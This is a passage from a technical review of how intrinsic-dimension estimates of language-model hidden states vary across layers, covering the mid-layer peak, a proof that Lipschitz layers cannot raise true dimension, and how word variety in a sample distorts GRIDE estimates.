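| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

In all six models, ID rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The TwoNN peaks are all about 19 to 22, although the longest vectors have more than twice as many coordinates as the shortest. The Levina–Bickel estimates are 4 to 8 higher, so the peak heights agree only when the same method is used. Small samples also tend to make high estimates too low. Since every model had the same small sample size, this could make the peaks look more alike than they are.

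Mabrok places the peaks at roughly 40% to 60% of depth, including layer 20 of 48 in GPT-2 XL and layer 13 of 24 in OPT-1.3B. The OPT result fits poorly with Cheng and Antonello's brain-activity results, which suggest a peak at about 70% of depth in this model, not 54%. Cheng and Antonello used only last tokens, while Mabrok used tokens from every position. Measuring both sets of activations with the same estimator would show whether the choice of tokens explains the difference.

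Mabrok takes the similarity across the three families as evidence that the geometry comes from predicting the next token in natural language, rather than from a particular architecture or training procedure. But all the text is from English Wikipedia, and all six models are transformers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training task from that of the architecture.

### Examples in the prompt and fine-tuning

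The profile can change with the prompt, even when the model and questions stay the same. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked the questions alone and after up to five worked examples, and fine-tuned each model on a small set of similar questions. They estimated ID with GRIDE from the 16th and 32nd neighbours of each prompt's last token.

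| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | ID at the peak, around layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 62.1% | 14 |
| Five worked examples | 65.1% | 16.5 |
| Fine-tuned, question alone | 64.8% | 21 |

Worked examples and fine-tuning gave almost the same accuracy but clearly different peak heights. The peak's position was more stable, and the peak also appeared at layer 15 or 16 on a second collection of about 6,700 questions.

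In all the models, the profiles were similar in the early layers and diverged from the middle onward. In Llama-3-8B, ID dropped sharply in the three layers after the peak, then declined gradually when the prompt contained examples but rose again when the prompt had none. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* also reports that more examples lower ID at the last layer. This held for most of the Pythia models tested with up to 50 arithmetic examples, but not for Pythia-2.8B. The later half of a profile therefore depends partly on the task and the prompt, so a measurement on ordinary text does not predict it well.

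The peak was weaker in the Llama-2 models and absent in Llama-2-7B, which answered only 37.5% of the questions correctly without examples, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This fits the finding that the peak depends on how well a model can do the task.

These results are compatible with those of Kim, who reports that fine-tuning and other training after the main stage changed the unevenness of the feed-forward profile by at most 10%, because a profile can change shape while its unevenness, a single number, stays the same. For example, Profile A in the first example would have the same standard deviation if its seven values appeared in any other order. Kim also used general text, whereas Doimo and colleagues used the kind of question on which they had fine-tuned the models.

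The table compares these tests with the original three-corpus experiment. Only Kim's includes text in a language other than English.

| Study | Models | Texts | Measure | What held | What changed or failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Five, with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters | Novels, Wikipedia, the Pile | GRIDE, last-token hidden states | Peak in nearly the same layers of each model on all three corpora | Height varied, and OPT peaked late |
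| Doimo and colleagues | Six Llama and Mistral models | Multiple-choice questions | GRIDE, last-token hidden states | Early layers, and peak position in Llama-3-8B | Peak height and later layers changed, and Llama-2-7B had no peak |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* | 28 | Multiple-choice questions, with arithmetic and year comparisons for Pythia | Four nearest-neighbour estimators, mainly on feed-forward outputs | Hump with all four estimators | Hump depended on task and accuracy, and was less clear in the residual stream |
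| Mabrok | Six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models | Wikipedia | TwoNN and Levina–Bickel, hidden states of all tokens | Middle-layer peak, with TwoNN heights of 19 to 22 | Height differed between estimators, and OPT-1.3B peaked earlier than expected |
| Kim | 58, but only Qwen3-8B for the corpus test | Five English corpora and one Chinese | PCA with a cosine threshold, feed-forward activations | Shape and position across corpora | Higher values in Chinese, and no rise in the middle in 24% of models, including OLMo-2-7B |

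## Whether nearest-neighbour estimates track intrinsic dimension

The hump recurs in many models and corpora, but this does not show that the estimates measure intrinsic dimension (ID). Schulte and Rügamer argued at the AISTATS conference in May 2026 that the estimates do not measure it. According to their proof, the true ID of a network's representations cannot rise from one layer to the next, so a rising estimate must reflect something else.

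### Why a layer cannot raise the dimension

The proof uses pointwise dimension, which describes how quickly the number of points near a given point falls as the distance shrinks. In an even two-dimensional cloud, for example, a tenth of the radius holds $1/10^2$ as many points, and the exponent, 2, is the dimension. If $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the whole distribution that lies within radius $r$ of the point $x$, the pointwise dimension at $x$ is

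$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

Because this quantity is defined as a limit, it depends only on arbitrarily small distances. TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and GRIDE are all designed to estimate it, and they would converge to it if the sample grew without bound and the neighbourhoods shrank to zero size.

A Lipschitz map is a function that, for some fixed number $L$, never leaves two points more than $L$ times as far apart as they started. Schulte and Rügamer list linear layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions as Lipschitz maps. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz.

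Let $\mu$ be the distribution before a layer $f$, and $\nu$ the distribution after it. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within $L\rho$ of $f(x)$, so the larger ball after the layer holds at least as much of the distribution as the smaller ball did before it:

$$\nu\big(B(f(x),L\rho)\big)\;\ge\;\mu\big(B(x,\rho)\big).$$

Now take logarithms and divide by $\log(L\rho)$. This is negative when the radius is small, so the inequality reverses:

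$$\frac{\log \nu(B(f(x),L\rho))}{\log(L\rho)}\;\le\;\frac{\log\mu(B(x,\rho))}{\log\rho+\log L}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log\rho$ falls without limit while $\log L$ stays the same, so the stretch factor stops mattering. The left side becomes the dimension after the layer and the right side the dimension before it. A Lipschitz map can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening a sheet onto a line, but cannot raise it.

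A true intrinsic dimension profile could therefore only stay level or fall, but nearly every published profile rises in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates are unreliable even for comparing layers.

This argument also works if the data lie on several separate surfaces, because the proof applies to each one. Schulte and Rügamer measured the images of one category at a time in the image classifier ResNet-34, and the estimates still rose across layers.

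### Why text has dimension zero

Their other theoretical result applies only to models that read tokens. A vocabulary is finite and every text has a finite length, so all possible texts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A layer can therefore produce only a countable set of hidden states, each with some positive probability. A ball around one of these states holds at least that state's probability, however small the ball is. As the ball shrinks, the numerator in the formula stays bounded while the denominator grows without limit, so the dimension is zero. Schulte and Rügamer exempt images, because light varies continuously and pixels only record it approximately.

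For language models, this makes the first proof unnecessary. The true dimension is zero in every layer, whether or not the model has been trained. But this also makes pointwise dimension of little use for describing the clouds that researchers measure. With 50,000 vocabulary entries, there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 cannot reveal the gaps between them. Similarly, people's heights and weights, rounded to the nearest millimetre and gram, form a countable set, but describing each person still takes two numbers.

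Schulte and Rügamer suggest that, as a minimum test, a future estimator's estimates should not rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network. They acknowledge that passing this test would not be sufficient. An estimator that returned zero for every point cloud would be useless, yet it would pass and would be exactly right for text.

### Underestimation that varies between clouds

Researchers often treat a high ID estimate as a lower bound. To measure how far it can fall below the true dimension, Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension, with 20 samples for each dimension. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension by more as it increased, and changing the number of neighbours did not correct this. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a space with more coordinates had little effect on the estimates.

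This bias cannot explain the early rise by itself. If the estimate always increased with the true dimension, it would fall whenever the true dimension fell, even if it was always too low. For the estimate to rise while the true dimension falls, the error must also depend on something else that changes from layer to layer.

The spread of vector lengths is one such property. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, tested an estimator that combines neighbour distances with the angles between neighbours and corrects both using simulated samples. On a 70-dimensional cloud whose points had very unequal lengths, it returned 22.8, but it returned 71.9 after they removed the differences in length. These figures do not apply directly to GRIDE, which uses no angles, but they show that two clouds of the same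 dimension can give very different estimates.

### Neighbour distances, vector length and entropy

To find out what causes the rise in language models, Schulte and Rügamer collected the last token's hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 WikiText prompts. They ran GRIDE with six pairs of neighbours, from the 1st and 2nd to the 32nd and 64th, and averaged the results. The estimates rose in all three models, mainly in the early layers.

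In those layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratio closer to one. If a typical point's 32nd neighbour is 10 units away and its 64th is 11, the ratio is 1.10, which corresponds to an ID of about 7. Adding 10 units to both distances lowers the ratio to 1.05 and doubles the ID to about 14, whereas doubling both distances changes neither the ratio nor the ID. In later layers, the farther distances grow slightly faster, and the estimates fall a little.

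Schulte and Rügamer then compared the ID profile with other properties of the vectors:

| Property | Change across the layers | Could it explain the rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of coordinates | None, 4,096 throughout | No |
| Cosine similarity between prompts | Little, although Pythia's is much higher throughout | No |
| Length of the vectors | Grows much as the neighbour distances do | Only if the growth is uneven |
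| Entropy of the centred cloud | Rises early and falls later, as ID does | Possibly |

They think neighbours probably move apart because the vectors grow longer. But growth that is equal in all directions cannot raise the estimate of intrinsic dimension (ID). In the convolutional image networks they tested, the vectors mostly became shorter with depth, yet ID still rose in the early layers.

Entropy is a better candidate because it depends on how the variance is divided among directions. Schulte and Rügamer subtracted the average vector from each last-token cloud and computed the cloud's matrix-based entropy. The resulting curve closely resembled the ID curve in all three language models, with a similar match in image models. They propose that an ID profile really describes how widely variance is spread over linear directions. Unlike the token-level entropy that dips in Pythia's middle layers,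 this measure excludes first-token vectors.

The two measures have similar curves, but they are not interchangeable. When Lee and colleagues shuffled words, the TwoNN estimate and the PCA count moved in opposite directions. The spread of variance may explain the usual layer profile but not every difference in estimated ID.

### A strip that looks like a line

The theorem concerns the limit as distance goes to zero, but an estimator can use only the distances between the points it has. If those distances are much larger than the width of a thin strip, the estimate is close to 1. If a map then widens the strip, the estimate rises towards 2, even though the strip was always two-dimensional.

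Wang and Marron (2007), in *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning*, generated three strips of this kind, each with 100 points spread along a segment of length 1 and random vertical scatter. For each point, they chose two others at about a given distance from it and measured the angle between the lines to them. The angle is close to zero if the points lie on a line and averages 45° if they fill a plane. The table shows the dimensions converted from their average angles, along with the entropy that follows from the variances in the two directions.

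| Vertical scatter | Dimension at short distances | Dimension at long distances | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.03 | 1.76 | 1.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 0.69 |

The pointwise dimension is 2 in every row because the scatter always gives the cloud some width. Multiplying the vertical coordinate by 300 turns a strip like the first into one like the third. The theorem applies to this map, which is Lipschitz with $L = 300$, but the estimated dimension nearly doubles. Entropy also rises, as it did in Schulte and Rügamer's measurements.

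Applying Wang and Marron's example to layers is an inference, since they were not writing about neural networks. But a layer can stretch some directions more than others. A rise in estimated ID may therefore mean that the layer has amplified existing differences that were too small to affect the neighbour distances, rather than created new dimensions.

Specialists in dimension estimation have long treated intrinsic dimension (ID) as dependent on scale. Facco and colleagues present TwoNN as a way to count the "soft" directions, in which the data vary substantially, and to separate them from directions in which the data vary only slightly. *Dimension Estimation Using Random Connection Models* (2017) treats the dimension as a function of the chosen resolution. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* states that the ID of almost any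 real dataset depends on the scale. All of these accounts allow the number of soft directions to rise from layer to layer.

### Self-attention and the maximum stretch

Self-attention is the only standard part of a transformer that might break the Lipschitz condition. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that the usual form can stretch distances between inputs by an unlimited factor if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this and restrict their result to bounded inputs, for which the factor has a maximum.

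This restriction excludes little in practice. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) notes that a trained network meets the boundedness condition automatically, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the set of possible inputs is finite. In Pythia, normalisation also keeps the vectors entering each attention block within a fixed range.

The maximum stretch can still be large. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for unmasked attention with inputs in a fixed range, it grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. Going from 20 tokens to 1,024 would raise this upper bound about sevenfold. The size of $L$ doesn't matter for the proof, but it affects how much a layer can change the distances that an estimator uses.

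### What a layer takes as input

A more serious difficulty is that the last token's next hidden state depends, through attention, on the earlier tokens as well as on its own current state. Schulte and Rügamer describe this dependence but still apply the theorem to last-token clouds. The following objection does not seem to appear in any published reply.

Suppose every text has two tokens, with independent values $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and their vectors are $(a, 0)$ and $(b, 0)$. The last-token vectors lie on a line, so their cloud has dimension 1. An attention block then copies the first token's value into the second coordinate of the last token, which becomes $(b, a)$. The last-token vectors now fill a square, so their cloud has dimension 2. The block is a Lipschitz map, but the theorem applies to the two vectors taken together, which have dimension 2 before and after, and not to the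 last vector alone.

Pythia's first layer does something similar when it separates sequences that end in "the". These sequences share one last-token vector at layer 0, so no function of that vector alone could separate them. If we ignore the result about countable sets and treat the clouds as continuous, the dimension of the last-token cloud can therefore rise as attention brings in context, up to the dimension of the whole sequence.

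The objection partly applies to prompt-level clouds too. In Viswanathan and colleagues' particle picture, each layer applies the same function to every token of a text, so the theorem could hold. In Pythia, however, the function also depends on the token's position, so two copies of "the" in the same text can separate too.

That explanation does not apply to convolutional image networks, because researchers measure a layer's complete output, which is what the next layer receives. For those networks, the contradiction between the theorem and the estimates must come from measuring at a finite scale.

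### Token embeddings and the manifold hypothesis

ID estimators generally assume that the data lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions around every point. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption on the embedding tables of four models. Around each token, they counted how many others lay within a given radius and plotted the count against the radius on logarithmic scales. The slope is the dimension. On a manifold that is not too sharply curved, the slope should stay constant over short distances, so they looked for tokens where it changed significantly.

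| Model | Tokens tested | Tokens that fail the test | Median dimension at smaller radii | Median dimension at larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the test in Pythia, and passing does not show that a token's surroundings are smooth. The failures could also come from a sharply curved manifold, since Robinson and colleagues judged the range of valid radii from plots of a sample of tokens. For ID estimates, the medians matter more than the failures. In Pythia, the median dimension falls from 108 to 5 as the radius grows, so even layer 0 has no single dimension to estimate.

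A few unusual vectors can also distort an estimate for a whole embedding table. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) reports a TwoNN estimate of 294 for Qwen3.8-27B, which fell to 42 after the researchers removed the shortest vectors. Simple geometry suggests why. If most vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, they are 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1 away from any vector near the origin. The short vectors therefore become the nearest neighbours of most other vectors, at almost equal distances. TwoNN gives a high ID when the ratio of a vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours is close to one.

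Both studies examined embedding tables, which contain each vocabulary entry once. A cloud of last-token activations at layer 0 contains common words many times, and later layers add context, so neither result shows how large the errors are in the layers around the intrinsic dimension peak.

### Replies and a more accurate name

As of early December 2026, no paper appears to have answered Schulte and Rügamer's argument directly. Huang and colleagues accept the distinction between an estimator's behaviour and the true dimension, but when they applied a corrected version of GRIDE to four image networks, the profiles still rose and then fell. Underestimation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, at least in those networks.

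Osman and colleagues cite the argument as a reason for caution but do not try to refute it. In Qwen3-8B, they found a middle-layer peak at six neighbourhood sizes, from the 8th and 16th neighbours to the 256th and 512th, which they call a genuine property of how representations change across layers. This makes the peak harder to dismiss as an effect of one scale, but it does not contradict the theorem, because even the 8th neighbour is far from the limit of zero distance.

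Researchers also continue to use the profile of TwoNN estimates across layers. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which concerns how to divide capacity among a model's layers, reports that the estimates rise, peak in the middle-to-deep layers and then gradually decline. The pattern appeared in models of several sizes and from an early training checkpoint onward. The estimates can be useful for dividing capacity even if they don't measure the dimension of a manifold.

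The theorem also cannot explain why Cheng and colleagues found no peak in untrained models and a much lower one for shuffled text. An untrained transformer is built from the same kinds of Lipschitz maps as a trained one, so passing text through such maps is not enough to produce the peak.

The profile is therefore reproducible, but "intrinsic dimension" may be the wrong name for it. Wang and Marron's term, "effective dimension", fits better if the researcher also states which neighbours the estimate compares. The peak Cheng and Antonello found at layer 13 of Pythia-6.9B would then mean that the distances to a text's nearer and farther neighbours are closest to equal at that layer.

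## How word variety in the sample changes the estimate

When researchers use estimates of intrinsic dimension (ID) to compare kinds of words or texts, the result can depend on how many different words each sample contains. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 texts that stopped at a noun and 10,000 that stopped at a preposition. The noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition sample only about 43. Nouns had clearly higher ID in nearly every layer. When the researchers instead used 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, with 400 texts for each word, the prepositions had the higher ID. The first result may therefore reflect the greater variety of words in the noun sample rather than richer meanings in nouns.

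### Samples with 1 to 10,000 different nouns

To isolate the effect of word variety, Osman and colleagues built 11 kinds of sample from WikiText, each with 10,000 texts. Each text has three complete sentences and a fourth that stops at a chosen noun, which supplies the last-token vector. The number of different final nouns in a sample ranges from one, shared by all the texts, to 10,000, with intermediate cases such as 250 nouns with 40 texts each. The words before the noun always vary, so even the single-noun sample contains 10,000 contexts. They drew each kind of sample four times with new texts, and the estimates barely changed between draws.

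The newer study used GRIDE at six scales. It uses $k$ for the rank of the farther neighbour, while the older study by Cheng and colleagues uses it for the nearer one. The pair of neighbours 32 and 64 is therefore $k = 64$ in the newer study and $k = 32$ in the older one. The formulas below use the newer study's notation.

### Neighbours that share a word

Ethayarajh (2019) found in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that a word's vectors in different contexts are more similar to each other than to the vectors of other words. Osman and colleagues therefore assume that each noun's vectors form their own small cloud.

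Let $N$ be the number of texts, $n$ the number of different nouns, and $m = N/n$ the number of texts per noun. Each vector has at most $m-1$ neighbours with the same noun. GRIDE compares the distances to neighbours $k/2$ and $k$, which leaves three possibilities:

- If $k < m$, both neighbours can share the vector's noun. The estimate then describes how one word's vectors vary with context, which the researchers call the local regime.
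- If $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour can share the noun but the farther one cannot.
- If $k/2 \ge m$, both neighbours must belong to other nouns. The estimate then describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime.

The transition begins at $m = k$ and ends at $m = k/2$. In terms of the number of nouns, it runs from

$$n = \frac{N}{k} \quad\text{to}\quad n = \frac{2N}{k}.$$

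With 10,000 texts, exactly one of the 11 samples falls inside the transition at each scale:

| Neighbours compared | Transition, in number of nouns | Sample inside the transition |
|---|---|---|
| 8th and 16th | 625 to 1,250 | 1,000 nouns, 10 texts each |
| 16th and 32nd | 312 to 625 | 500 nouns, 20 texts each |
| 32nd and 64th | 156 to 312 | 250 nouns, 40 texts each |
| 64th and 128th | 78 to 156 | 100 nouns, 100 texts each |
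| 128th and 256th | 39 to 78 | 50 nouns, 200 texts each |
| 256th and 512th | 20 to 39 | 25 nouns, 400 texts each |

This matches the measurements. At every scale, the samples with few nouns had low ID throughout the network and those with many nouns had high ID. One sample with an intermediate number of nouns had an ID close to the low group's in the early layers, but it rose to the high group's level by the end.

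If the formula is right, ID should depend only on the ratio $k/m$. For example, neighbours 8 and 16 with 10 texts per noun should give about the same estimate as neighbours 32 and 64 with 40 texts per noun, because $k/m$ is 1.6 in both cases. Osman and colleagues plotted ID against $k/m$ at layers 5, 21, 30 and 36 of Qwen3-8B. At each layer, the curves for all six scales overlapped, with more scatter at layer 36, the last. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so the overlap is strong evidence for the formula.

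### Why the estimates differ between the regimes

The formula gives the location of the transition but not the size or direction of the change in ID. Simple geometry suggests why ID is higher afterwards. Suppose vectors for the same noun are about 5 units apart and vectors for different nouns about 10. If the 32nd and 64th neighbours both belong to other nouns, they might be 10 and 10.2 units away, which gives an ID of about 35. If only the 64th does, the distances might be 5 and 10, which gives an ID of about 1. A gap between the clouds of vectors for different nouns therefore lowers the estimate during the transition. In later layers the clouds begin to mix, so the gap closes and the estimate rises.

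This could explain a sharp second peak that appeared in the last layers only for samples in the transition between the two regimes. Osman and colleagues regard that peak as an artefact of the transition. The main peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so word variety alone does not produce it.

Within the local regime, samples with fewer nouns had higher ID. The researchers suggest that more texts per noun reveal more of how its meaning varies with context. But a known bias would have the same effect, because Denti and colleagues found that estimates fall when a neighbourhood covers much of a cloud. A neighbourhood that reaches the 64th neighbour covers most of a cloud of 100 vectors but only a small part of a cloud of 10,000. Running GRIDE on artificial clouds of fixed dimension, with the same numbers of points, would show how much of the difference comes from this bias.

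In the global regime (neighbours 256 and 512), ID rose with the number of nouns but soon levelled off. The profiles for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical. With 2,500 nouns, at least 99.4% of a vector's 512 nearest neighbours already belong to other nouns, and with 5,000 at least 99.8% do. Osman and colleagues take the similar profiles as a sign that 10,000 texts are enough for a stable estimate. The similarity shows that adding nouns no longer matters, but the study kept the number of texts fixed, so a larger sample could still give a higher ID.

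### Same-word neighbours in the last layers

Osman and colleagues also tested the assumption that each noun forms its own cloud. For each vector, they measured what share of the $m-1$ nearest neighbours ended on the same noun. This share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but in the last layers it fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied samples. That is still about 1,000 times the share expected by chance with 5,000 nouns, but many neighbours belong to other nouns even where the formula would allow all of them to match.

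The decline makes sense because the last layers predict the next word. The vectors for "bank" in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" may need to lead to different next words, while those for two different nouns may need to lead to the same next word. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) similarly conclude that transformers lose some information about word identity in exchange for compact, predictive representations. The regimes are therefore easiest to tell apart in the early and middle layers, where the main ID peak usually occurs.

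The transition also came at the predicted point in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models (410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B). It also appeared with the Levina–Bickel estimator and in samples that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives, adverbs and names. All the texts came from English Wikipedia, and the models did not include OPT. The counting argument does not depend on language or architecture, but how tightly a word's vectors cluster might depend on them.

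### Comparing kinds of words

The formula may explain why the comparison of nouns and prepositions reversed. The researchers used neighbours 64 and 128, which put the transition from the local to the global regime between 78 and 156 equally frequent words. The original preposition sample, with 43 words, was mostly in the local regime, and the noun sample, with over 2,600, was mostly in the global one. With 400 texts per word, both samples are in the local regime, so the second comparison tests whether one preposition varies more with context than one noun does.

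Word variety in the sample plausibly changes the estimate. Using cosine similarity, Ethayarajh found that words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most context-dependent vectors in GPT-2 and two other models. But 25 prepositions are more than half of the prepositions in the sample, while 25 nouns are about 1% of the nouns, so a different choice of nouns might change the result.

The original comparison measures both the variety of words in a class and the variation of each word. English has far more nouns than prepositions, so the comparison reflects a real difference, but that difference cannot be attributed entirely to grammar or meaning.

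This affects how to read *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026), which studied BERT and GPT-2. It found higher dimension for nouns, verbs and other classes that readily gain new members than for short function words, and attributed this partly to richer meaning. According to Osman and colleagues, the paper notes that the two groups also differ in word variety but does not control for it. The result may hold when word variety is matched, but the reversal in Qwen3-8B shows that it may not.

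An earlier study, *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), drew 50 examples of each part of speech and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes in BERT. It found that the geometry of a class depended on how many different words the class contained, so equal numbers of examples are not enough to make two classes comparable.

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) instead found each word's neighbours among all the other words in the same document, then averaged the results by word class. Across 539 documents from the Pile, the ID of function words rose and fell earlier than that of content words. In Gemma-2-2B, the ID of function words first peaked at layer 6, while that of nouns and adjectives peaked later.

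Drawing neighbours from the whole document gives every class the same set of possible neighbours, but some words still repeat far more often than others. The documents average about 1,200 words, so "the" might occur 60 times and a typical noun once or twice. Many neighbours of an occurrence of "the" can therefore also be "the", while most of a noun's neighbours must be other words. The estimator chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each word, which may reduce this problem but does not remove it.

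Repetition could also contribute to another result from Vallisa and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell function words from content words using only the ID and neighbour changes of each word across the layers of four models. It was right 88% of the time, and 59% when they shuffled each word's measurements. They conclude that geometry encodes grammatical role independently of word identity. A classifier given only how often each word occurs in its document might also do well, because function words repeat so often. Comparing the two classifiers would show how much the geometry adds.

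### The five-model study

Osman and colleagues did not apply their formula to the five-model study, so the following is an inference. Cheng and colleagues also used clouds of 10,000 last-token vectors, often with the 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours. Under the formula, if all final words were equally common, the transition would fall between 156 and 312 different final words.

Real text mixes the two regimes because a few words are very common. At this scale, a word is in the local regime if it ends more than 64 of the 10,000 sequences, or 0.64%. Roughly 20 English words and punctuation marks are this common, and together they make up about a third of ordinary text. Most other words end fewer than 32 sequences and are in the global regime.

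The mix of common and rarer words in the sample could affect the height of a peak, because GRIDE in effect averages the log ratios of all points. Suppose that common words alone would give an ID of 15 and rarer words an ID of 40. The combined estimate is about 26 if common words make up a third of the cloud and about 22 if they make up half, even though the model represents each word the same way in both cases.

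This is one way the missing capitals in Bookcorpus could lower its peak, because "The" and "the" become the same token. Counting how often each final token occurs in the three corpora would be a simple first test.

Word variety also affects comparisons between models, because their scales differ. A word is in the local regime only if it ends more than 32 sequences for OPT on WikiText, or more than 256 for Mistral on the Pile, and only a few words are that common. Cheng and colleagues found stable results when they halved and doubled the scale, but this change moves relatively few words from one regime to the other, so word variety could still have an effect.

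Word variety cannot explain why the peak largely disappeared in shuffled text, because the shuffled samples have about the same mix of final words as the originals. The smaller, late peak is less certain, because it occurs where Osman and colleagues found an artificial one. Checking whether it remains when every final word is equally frequent would help show whether it is also artificial.

The arithmetic questions given to Pythia are an extreme case because they all ended with the same answer cue. Because of this, the estimate was entirely local, and the height of their hump cannot be compared with the height of a peak measured on ordinary text.

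### Making a fair comparison

Two samples are easier to compare if a researcher matches or reports the following:

| Property | Reason |
|---|---|
| Number of texts | High estimates are especially sensitive to sample size |
| Number of different final tokens, and texts per token | Together with the scale, these determine the regime |
| Ranks of both neighbours | The same $k$ can refer to the nearer or the farther one |
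| Length of the texts | Longer texts tend to have higher ID |
| Share of same-word neighbours at each layer | The formula is less reliable where words mix |

Counting tokens instead of words matters because a tokenizer may split a long word into pieces, and the last vector then belongs to the final piece. The count can therefore differ between OPT and Pythia even for the same texts.

*Less is More* (2025) measured local intrinsic dimension (ID) in the last layer of RoBERTa and found that the estimates depended on the number of neighbours and became more stable with more texts. Baroni and colleagues found that maximum ID mostly increased with text length across their datasets. They also compared pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Both sentences in a pair ended with the same word, but that word differed between pairs. They therefore trust the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous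 sentences but warn that the final words may have shaped the overall profile.

Samples that end on the same words can still differ in other ways. Osman and colleagues point out that texts from a specialised field may cluster more tightly than general ones. If 400 medical texts and 400 general texts all end on "cell", the two samples have the same word variety, but the medical vectors may be closer together because the texts share a subject. The formula cannot account for this because it uses only the counts of the final words.
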